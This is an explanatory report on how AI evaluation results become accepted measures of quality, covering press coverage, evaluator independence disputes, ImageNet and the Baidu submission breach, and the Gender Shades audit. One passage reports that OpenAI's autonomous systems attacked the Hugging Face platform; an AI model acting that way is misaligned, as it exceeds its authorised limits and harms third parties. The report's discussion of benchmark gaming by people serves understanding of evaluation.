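# How AI evaluation results come to count as measures of quality: press coverage, regulation, purchasing and competition between labs

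## How test results reach the press, regulators and buyers

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Universities, companies, nonprofits and governments publish many such tests, and most of the results interest only specialists. A few become figures that journalists quote, legislators write into rules, purchasing departments ask for and rival developers try to beat. Whether a result spreads that far depends not only on its accuracy but also on who published it, who repeated it and who stood to gain.

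In an evaluation, an examiner sets tasks for a system and judges how it handles them, as in a driving test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows systems to be compared. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset of questions with accepted answers and a metric that turns a system's responses into a number. An audit is an outside examination of a product or company for a specific fault, usually with published results, like a restaurant hygiene inspection. A leaderboard is a regularly updated public ranking by score. An index combines several indicators into one score or grade, as a credit score combines a person's debts with their record of repayment. These forms overlap in practice, since leaderboards often display benchmark scores and an index may average a dozen benchmarks.

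### Why buyers rely on scores

Developers do not fully know in advance what a new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will be good at. These models learn by predicting the next word of a text. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers cannot easily foresee which tasks this training will equip a model for. People therefore test models to choose one for a job, to follow the field's progress or to assess risk.

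Buyers also face the problem of what economists call a credence good, a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair, for example, still does not know whether the car needed it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI and treats scores as stand-ins for abilities that customers cannot assess directly. Suppose a law firm has a model search 400 contracts for a dangerous clause, and the model flags 31. The firm can check those 31, but to learn how many the model missed, a lawyer would have to read the other 369, which is the work the firm bought the model to avoid.

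In some uses, people discover mistakes quickly, as a programmer does when generated code crashes. Accordingly, the customers in Dave and colleagues' model of the market weigh leaderboards against their own experience. Scores probably matter most where mistakes surface late or never, but buyers often cannot check the scores either. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they tested, or none. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

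### Who sees what

Buyers are one of six groups in the map that Dave and colleagues draw, and each group works from a different set of facts.

| Group | What it can observe | What it does with a result |
|---|---|---|
| Labs (companies and institutes that develop large AI models) | Their own user data, internal safety tests and sales; also public scores, rivals' results, press coverage and policy requirements | Release models and adjust training |
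| Evaluators | Models' answers to their tests, within the access they have | Design benchmarks, publish scores, retire old tests |
| Consumers, from individuals to large organisations | Leaderboards, news coverage, their own experience | Adopt a model or switch |
| Regulators | Leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports, news coverage | Require tests or disclosure, or issue voluntary guidance |
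| Funders | Scores, market adoption, the mood of the press, past incidents | Allocate capital |
| Media | Scores, market shifts, incidents, regulatory action | Choose what to cover |

Only the labs see both the inside of the product and the public reaction to it. Regulators cannot directly observe a model's abilities or its users' satisfaction, and CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* reports that many policymakers are also unclear about how the tests work. Funders give money to labs with high scores, which makes a high score worth more to every lab that comes after.

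A hypothetical case shows how the groups connect. A university publishes a benchmark for reading insurance contracts, and a lab called Larch comes first with 76 points to a rival's 74. Larch opens its product announcement with the result. A news site, working from the announcement, runs the headline "Larch builds best AI for contracts" and doesn't mention the two-point margin until the ninth paragraph. An insurer that is undecided between the two labs, and has no cheap way to test either product, copies the ranking into its comparison sheet and signs with Larch. An investment fund sees the first place and the new customer and offers Larch money for its next model, and Larch's managers then have to decide what to train it for.

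Suppose that the benchmark score depends on two abilities, with 80% of the weight on reasoning and 20% on clear communication, whereas the insurer's staff need 40% reasoning and 60% communication. Multiplying each ability by its weight and adding gives these totals:

| | Reasoning | Communication | Benchmark score | Value to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch now | 80 | 60 | 76 | 68 |
| Rival now | 70 | 90 | 74 | 82 |
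| Larch, if it trains for reasoning | 90 | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| Larch, if it trains for communication | 80 | 70 | 78 | 74 |

Nobody in this example has cheated, but the insurer has bought the worse product for its purposes. Larch could raise its score by eight points by training for reasoning and by only two by training for communication, even though better communication would help the insurer more. A lab that wants to rank higher on the leaderboard therefore trains for reasoning.

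Both the sequence and the arithmetic simplify a simulation by Dave and colleagues, which has six abilities instead of two and rounds of about a month. They treat the result as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimise for it. In their account, this happens only if the benchmark's weights differ from customers' needs and labs discover that spending aimed at the benchmark raises scores faster than spending aimed at customers. The researchers chose the weights themselves, using the tests of 2023 as a guide, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work but not how large the effect is in the real market.

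Scores can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which means a high score partly reflects memory. A lab can get a similar effect without any leak by training on examples that closely resemble the test's, and Branford and Kraft mention a suspicion that this has happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Some evaluators therefore keep a private test set, questions they withhold from developers. Dave and colleagues used a simulation to study the effect of doing so. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Benchmarks can move towards saturation quickly. When the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, available models scored 2%. OpenAI's o3 model reached 25.2% a month later, according to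 TIME.

### What the press takes from companies

Larch's headline began as Larch's own announcement, and research suggests this is common. Nielsen reviews the studies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In 2018 a team at Oxford's Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice academia's share. Researchers in Canada found that the press there covered AI more as business than as science and gave space to very few critics. A review of 30 published studies found that most described coverage as largely positive and framed in economic terms.

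Most of the studies behind these figures predate the boom in generative AI, and an article about a product launch can still be hostile to the product. Nielsen also cites work on the opposite failing, coverage that dwells on human extinction. But more recent observers of the press describe much the same habits. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon observes a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, says the press lacks follow-up stories on whether the product worked and whether anyone adopted it. Porto mainly blames the speed of the news, since a story can lose its value in a day.

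Test scores are convenient for journalists on deadline because they are quick to report, rank the models, and often come with the launch. Branford and Kraft count journalists among the people who rely on benchmarks and pass them on, and cite a March 2023 Forbes story reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4 beat 90% of would-be lawyers on the bar exam. An outside body whose findings contradict the launch claims, or come out three months later, has to get press coverage some other way.

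### What makes an evaluator independent

If companies supply so much of the news, a result from someone else ought to carry extra weight. In an independent evaluation, a body other than the developer designs and runs the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations alongside reviews of the company's own methods and probing by subject experts, but only the first clearly fits this definition. The definition also doesn't specify who pays, what the evaluator may see or what it may publish. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes policymakers increasingly turning to evaluators who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

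Evaluators' access to AI companies became a public dispute in autumn 2026. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. In November the company named four organisations as "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the terms fell far short of the promise. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, the assessors have very narrow remits, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von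 Arx thinks evaluators find their blind spots through such conversations. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Anthropic promised to go further than its rival OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. But Anthropic still decides who gets access. A month earlier, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute might not get new models from either company. Evaluators who do get access may find it limited. Axios' *The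 people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described testers who share a single connection to a model, soon reach its usage cap and sometimes have days to do testing they once had weeks for.

Funding is hard to separate from influence. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government money would be better. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises charitable funding too, arguing that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, share staff with the AI industry and have grown on donations from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted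 AI cops*, reported that others have criticised evaluators on the same ground. The Forum has published minimum conditions for independent evaluation, but Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out that they cannot remove the incentive for evaluators to be lenient if they hope to be invited back. This incentive does not prove that anyone softened a report. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that labs no longer pick their own.

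FrontierMath shows why disclosure matters even if everyone behaves well. OpenAI had paid for the creation of the benchmark, and Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep the partnership quiet until the release of o3. OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. The top score, OpenAI's 25.2%, may have been obtained honestly, but people who read about it in December 2024 did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

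Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has removed a lot. Another person told Reuters that the details a lab wants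 to redact can be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

### Four signs of recognition

An independent, well-made test can still have no effect. Outside observers can judge whether a test has come to count as a measure of quality by how other people use it, and they can look for four signs.

One sign that a test result has come to count as a measure of quality is that the press cites it to judge systems. The evidence for this is an article that gives the result as a reason for calling a model better or less safe. A story that only reports that a test exists does not qualify, and a figure copied from a press release is weak evidence because so much coverage starts there.

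Labs may also report the result unprompted, in a model announcement or in a system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. One lab's report is weak evidence that the test has come to count as a measure of quality, because a lab can pick a test on which its model scores best. The evidence is stronger when several competitors report the same test, and stronger still when a lab publishes a table in which a rival scores higher.

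Regulation or purchasing refers to a test only if a statute, tender or contract names it or demands a result on it. The European Union's AI Act requires testing of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, and standardised evaluation of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but these general duties do not name any particular benchmark or demand a result on one.

The last sign, and the hardest to establish, is that developers change products because of the result. Useful evidence includes a dated statement in which a lab links a repair to the finding, or an improvement limited to the fault that the test exposed. A higher score is not enough, as Larch's customer found.

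The main difficulty is showing that an AI product improved because a test result was published. AI products improve constantly with more data, computing power and competition, so a model that fails a test in March might have passed by September even if nobody had published the result. The lab may also have started fixing the problem before the result came out. And if testers single out the worst performers, those performers will tend to look better at the next measurement, since a very bad result usually includes some bad luck.

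A comparison group helps separate an audit's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. Suppose an audit names three companies whose software makes errors in 30% of cases, and a year later the rate is 10%. Over the same year, the rate at similar companies that the audit did not name falls from 30% to 22%. Then 8 of the 20 points would probably have come without the audit, which leaves about 12 that it may have caused. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, and it will be too low if the unnamed companies read the audit and fixed their software in response. Researchers did later test named and unnamed companies side by side after Gender Shades, an audit of face analysis software. Where nobody has made such a comparison, the evidence for a test's influence comes from when companies made changes and what they say about their motives.

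## ImageNet and the 2012 jump in image recognition

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was an annual contest for image-recognition software that began in 2010. There is a fairly full record of when companies changed course and what they said about the change. University researchers designed and ran the contest, so it was an independent evaluation, although Google and Facebook helped sponsor it and Google also entered.

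### How the contest worked

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs. By 2012 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, collected pictures through search engines, and paid online workers to check that each picture matched its category.

The contest used 1,000 of these categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, then ran them on 100,000 new images whose labels the organisers kept hidden. A server compared the programs' answers with the hidden labels.

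Each image had only one label, even if it showed several things. The organisers' example is a picture of a strawberry and an apple with the label "strawberry". Nothing in the picture shows which fruit the label names, so the rules allowed five answers per image. The answers "apple, bowl, fig, strawberry, lemon" would count as correct because they include the label, but replacing "strawberry" with "orange" would make them a mistake, even though the picture contains an apple. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five answers matches the label, so a program that misses 16,400 of the 100,000 images has an error of 16.4%. In the early contests the organisers also tried counting only the first answer, and the entries finished in the same order.

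### Why AlexNet persuaded the doubters

The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 16.4% with a program now known as AlexNet. The runner-up, a team from Tokyo, had 26.2%, and the next two teams had 27.0% and 27.1%. Second, third and fourth place were thus within a point of each other, with AlexNet almost ten points ahead. (Some accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, which is the figure for a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures.)

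AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting internal values, of which AlexNet had 60 million. The idea was old, and most researchers in the field had given up on it for image recognition. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that banks were using a neural network to read cheques by the mid-1990s, but that attempts to apply the method to larger and more complex pictures went badly. AlexNet's leading rivals in 2012 used visual features that people had designed by hand, such as descriptions of local patterns of light and dark, and trained a simpler program to sort images by them.

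The 2012 result was hard to dismiss. The Toronto team hadn't designed the test, so it couldn't be accused of choosing one that favoured its method. The leading entries had trained on the same pictures, and the organisers had scored them against labels that no team had seen. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated that the gap between winner and runner-up was far too large to be due to chance. Other researchers could then try the method themselves, and in 2013 the vast majority of entries used the same type of network, which the organisers attributed to AlexNet's success. The contest drew 24 teams that year, more than in the previous three years combined.

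| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The last two figures come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which also dates the end of the classification contest to 2017. By then the contest had little left to measure. The organisers had checked 1,500 test images by hand and found that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong.

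### From the contest to the press and the companies

Newspapers were slow to notice AlexNet's win. The New York Times ran two relevant articles in November 2012, but neither mentioned it. *For Web Images, Creating New Technology to Seek and Find* (2012) described the ImageNet database and an experiment Google had run on it. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) was a front-page article about neural networks, but the Toronto victory it reported was in a drug-discovery contest sponsored by Merck.

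The Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to the work. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) describes how Hinton instead founded a three-person company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Google won the auction. *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton* (21CTO) gives the price as $44 million and lists the other bidders as Baidu, Microsoft and the start-up DeepMind.

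The ImageNet result probably mattered a great deal to the bidders who set that price, but they were also buying other things. The University of Toronto, on the seller's side, stressed the result in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, which credited Krizhevsky and Sutskever with a system that had dramatically improved object recognition. Engadget's *Google acquires neural network startup that may help it hone speech* (2013) made the same connection. But *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) introduced DNNresearch as a specialist in getting machines to understand what people are trying to say. Hinton was also already famous, and the team had won the Merck prize.

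In August 2014 the New York Times reported that entrants in the ImageNet contest had halved their error rates in a year, though machines still saw less well than people. The NYU Center for Data Science summarised the article in *Computer Eyesight Gets a Lot More Accurate* (2014). This coverage fits the report's first sign of recognition, since the newspaper used the scores to judge how good the technology was.

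Labs also reported their results unprompted and tied them to products. After Google's win in 2014, Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images* described the progress as directly transferable to photo search, YouTube and self-driving cars. In *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel wrote on Microsoft's behalf that its team's work was already in use in Bing image search and in OneDrive, a storage service that had begun sorting customers' photographs by content. Both companies were praising their own research and had reasons to want better image search even without a contest, but the methods they described putting to use had stood out in the contest.

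### "Better than humans"

In February 2015 a Microsoft team in Beijing announced a top-5 error of 4.94%, below the human figure of 5.1%. The team put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the subtitle of its paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*.

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one annotator. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at roughly one a minute. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The organisers concluded that a person needs a lot of training to do well at this task, but the 5.1% came to be used as the error rate for humans in general. The 2026 textbook still gives about 5% as the error of "a trained human".

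With a sample of 1,500 images, chance alone could move the annotator's score by about a point in either direction. Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points amounts to two or three images. The choice of categories also affected the comparison. The contest included 120 breeds of dog, and 28 of the annotator's roughly 76 mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or species. Without those mistakes, the annotator's error rate would have been about 3.2%, well below Microsoft's.

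The Microsoft researchers acknowledged most of this. They wrote that the result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, and that their program still failed on pictures people find easy. It missed the correct label on 49% of the images of letter openers. Jian Sun, a member of the team, said that computers were better at telling breeds of sheep apart, whereas people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow. Both the paper and Microsoft's announcement included the caveat, but a headline has room only for the much shorter phrase "surpassing human-level performance".

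*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* describes a later, more careful comparison, a year-long experiment with five trained people. The researchers first relabelled 40,000 images so that a picture could have several correct answers. Models did not match the best of the five people until 2020. This suggests that the 2015 announcements were about five years early, even for the contest's own categories.

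### The Baidu submissions

The organisers let teams test programs on the server between contests but limited them to two submissions a week. According to a notice ImageNet (2015) published afterwards, a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions in one five-day stretch in March.

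In mid-May Baidu announced a record error of 4.58%, which its paper, *Deep Image* (2015), set beside the human 5.1%.

The team could benefit from extra submissions without seeing the hidden labels, because every score reveals a little about them. The organisers described two ways of using that information. The simpler one is to submit many near-identical versions and report the best. Suppose a team has 200 equally good versions, each with a true error of 4.7%. On 100,000 images, luck typically shifts a score by about 0.07 percentage points, so the luckiest version would score about 4.5% if these shifts were independent. In practice, similar programs make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Baidu's figure was 0.36 points below Microsoft's, so picking the luckiest version probably explains only part of the difference.

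The other way is to let the test scores decide what to work on next. A team that keeps whatever raises its score and drops whatever lowers it will gradually fit its program to those particular 100,000 images, and how much this was worth to Baidu is hard to reconstruct. (Labs would later gain from private trials of many model versions on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena.)

The organisers noticed the pattern on 14 May and contacted the team three days later. On 19 May they published a first notice without naming anyone. On 22 May they told the team that its results were not comparable with other people's and asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months. They named Baidu publicly on 2 June. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what the team called a mistake. Baidu then held an inquiry and said in a letter to staff that it had found Wu had directed junior engineers to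 exceed the limit. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that the company had dismissed Wu, citing "zero tolerance for such behaviour".

A commentary in The Conversation played down the offence, pointing out that the rules already let every team look at its test results and that Baidu had only looked more often than allowed. It also noted that MIT Technology Review had called the affair machine learning's "first cheating scandal". Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) covered it as a story about a supercomputer. Five years earlier, a consumer technology site would probably not have covered a breach of the submission rules in an academic image-labelling contest.

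### Can one dataset stand for vision?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to how people interpreted ImageNet scores. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, divided into arbitrary rooms such as the Carrot Room. They see a similar problem in ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and researchers cited rising scores as progress towards general visual ability, or even general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can support such claims, because somebody has to choose the pictures and categories, usually from whatever is easy to obtain. They call this a failure of construct validity, meaning that the test does not represent what people say it measures.

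In 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet competition added 90 dog breeds to test fine distinctions. This is a reasonable thing to test, but it makes the overall score depend on a skill that few people have or need. Samy Bengio, a researcher at Google, complained to the New York Times that year that most people were more interested in Lady Gaga than in a rare kind of diplodocus.

Raji and colleagues don't deny that such benchmarks are useful, and there is a strong case that ImageNet was. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace shared tests back to the American defence research agency DARPA, which adopted them in the late 1980s after years in which researchers promised a great deal and officials struggled to tell whether anything was improving. They argue that a score shows how well a program will do on more images from the same source if the test images are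 numerous, drawn at random and independent of the program. (Baidu's repeated submissions weakened that independence.) To conclude that image classification in general is improving, one also needs evidence that the gains carry over to other collections of pictures and that the categories are a fair sample of the wider task. They think ImageNet results can support claims about research progress when such conditions hold.

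The objection mostly doesn't affect AlexNet's victory, which came from comparing methods on the same pictures and didn't require the 1,000 categories to cover everything a person can see. The claim to have beaten humans depended on much more, and the later experiment with five people tested part of it. That experiment also used ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images built to resemble the original. The people were as accurate on the new images as on the old ones, but every model did worse. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original images and 10% higher on the new ones.

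## The Gender Shades audit of face analysis software

Gender Shades was an audit of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, tested the programs in April and May 2017 and published the results with fellow computer scientist Timnit Gebru in February 2018. Teams in the ImageNet contest had competed on one error rate for all the pictures, but an average can hide a program's poor results on one group of pictures. Buolamwini, who is black, had reason to suspect that face analysis software had this weakness. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, when she submitted photographs of herself, programs sometimes found no face, and when they did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

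### Building the test

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, first examined two collections of faces that researchers already used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% and 7.4%, so a program could have got every one of them wrong and still scored above 90%.

Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest steps as "lighter" and the three darkest as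 "darker", then split both groups by gender. Each of the four subgroups contains 21% to 30% of the faces.

Subgroup error is the percentage of faces in a subgroup that a program labels with the wrong gender, excluding faces it doesn't label. IBM's program mislabeled roughly 94 of about 270 portraits of darker-skinned women, an error of 34.7%, and roughly one of about 385 portraits of lighter-skinned men, an error of 0.3%. The error gap is the difference between a program's highest and lowest subgroup errors, which was 34.4 percentage points for IBM's program.

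| Program, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ (Megvii, China) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a company could use the figures in the last column alone to justify selling its program. On women with the darkest skin type, two of the programs had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

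Some of the African portraits had lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the errors. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, because that country's parliament had photographed people of many skin types in much the same way. In this group, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but it got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong. The researchers left open whether the cause was skin colour itself or face shapes and hairstyles that were rare in the pictures the programs had learned from.

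Gebru had joined Microsoft's research arm by the time the paper came out, and Microsoft's program had done best. Her affiliation probably matters little here, because the portraits came from public websites and the programs were on sale, so anyone who doubted the scores could repeat the test.

### Notice first, then names

Buolamwini sent the paper, with the company names removed, to the three companies on 19 December 2017. (*Gender Shades*, the MIT Media Lab's Q&A page about the project, gives 22 December.) The names became public on 9 February 2018, when the New York Times reported the study in *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy* (Lohr, 2018). Buolamwini presented the study at a conference on 24 February. Computer security researchers follow a similar order. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker, allow time for a repair, and then publish whether or not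 the flaw has been fixed.

Local papers picked up the Times article, including the Bend Bulletin, which ran it as *Facial recognition technology is accurate* (2018). The article gave each company's error rate on darker-skinned women and used the figures as evidence that the products worked well only for some customers. Coverage like this shows that a result has become a measure of quality, and none of it started from a company's announcement.

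*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up study, explains why the audit named several rivals at once. If auditors hide the vendors' names, the public has no particular company to press, and if they name only one, they lose the pressure of competition. When three companies appear in the same table, one that fixes its product makes the other two look worse, and journalists have a ranking to write about.

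### The retest of August 2018

All three companies released new versions, and on 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through them. Microsoft's gap fell by 19.28 points from its original 20.8, a reduction of 93%.

| Company | Days from notice to new version | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 | 1.52 | 93% |
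| Face++ | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 89% |
| IBM | 66 | 34.4 | 16.71 | 51% |
| Amazon | not in first audit | unknown | 31.37 | unknown |
| Kairos | not in first audit | unknown | 22.50 | unknown |

Microsoft's remaining gap comes from errors on about four of the 270 darker-skinned women, whereas IBM's program still misclassified about 46 of them. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not improve fairness by reducing accuracy elsewhere.

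IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women for its new version, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM's program attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the company had counted only answers that scored above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, as a customer who used the program without a cut-off would. In February IBM had promised the Times a nearly tenfold improvement for this group, which is consistent with its own figure but not with theirs.

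### Did the audit cause the repairs?

Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, are the closest thing to a comparison group. In August 2018 their overall error rates, 8.66% and 6.60%, were the highest of the five companies, though IBM's error rates on particular groups were still higher than these overall rates. Both Amazon's and Kairos's programs labelled every lighter-skinned man correctly.

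 Neither company's program had gone through the 2017 test, though, so nobody knows how fast they were improving without being named.

Amazon's missing score has a rough ceiling. A coin toss would get half the darker-skinned women wrong, so Amazon's gap was never above 50 points unless its program had once done worse than that. On that assumption, Amazon had closed at most 37% of its gap by August 2018, less than any of the three named companies. The same calculation for Kairos gives 55%, slightly more than IBM. But Kairos is a poor comparison because its managers had clearly read the audit. Raji and Buolamwini chose the company for its public response to Gender Shades.

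Of the three companies, IBM is the one for which the evidence that the audit led to a new model is weakest. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab in February 2018 that the company had been working on the new model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. Work would therefore have begun around May or June 2017, about half a year before Buolamwini notified the company. Puri added that IBM had taken up the questions she raised and tried her benchmark. The audit may therefore have affected how IBM checked and presented the new model more than its decision to build one. Both the quick release and the modest improvement fit that account.

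There is better evidence about why Microsoft updated its software. In February it said only that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. In June it announced that it had enlarged its training and test data, begun collecting pictures with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the program itself. It presented the update as a response to recent concerns about accuracy on darker-skinned women and linked to the Gender Shades project. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018) made the same connection in Fortune. Megvii had not answered Buolamwini by early February, and its reasons for updating Face++ are unknown. It released its new version one day after Microsoft's, which may be rivalry or coincidence.

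Luck explains little of the improvement. The auditors chose the companies because of their market position and because their programs were open to testing, not because they had scored badly, and they used the same portraits both times. The audit probably caused a good part of Microsoft's improvement and less of IBM's.

### Repairs on one task

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provided better evidence a year later, from Amazon's results. In October 2019, the study tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. It used 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities in each of the four subgroups. The programs had to find the face, name the celebrity, and judge gender, age and whether the person was smiling. An age within eight years of the truth counted as correct.

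| Gap between best and worst subgroup (points) | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Amazon's gap on gender classification was 31.37 points in August 2018. After Raji and Buolamwini named the company, Amazon released a new version, which had a gap of half a point on the celebrity photographs. Those photographs may be easier to classify than the 2018 pictures, but they were still hard enough to reveal a gap of 19 points for Clarifai. Amazon's change after being named is stronger evidence that naming has an effect than the 2018 comparison is.

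The 2018 paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the parliamentary benchmark, as IBM did, so the original repairs could have been tuned to those faces. Microsoft's gap stayed tiny on the celebrity test, which used entirely different faces, so its program had really improved at judging gender.

The improvement in gender classification did not extend to age. Microsoft's and Amazon's software both had accuracy gaps of about 29 points when classifying age and were least accurate for darker-skinned women, even though Microsoft had said its new data would cover age. Raji, Gebru and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. A shop that used the software to check whether customers were old enough to buy alcohol would have gained little from better gender classification.

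The size of this contrast is uncertain. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they might have been even larger earlier. Age is also harder to judge than gender (Microsoft's program was right about age 74% of the time and Amazon's 58%). With only 20 people in each subgroup, a few celebrities who look young for their age could change the result substantially.

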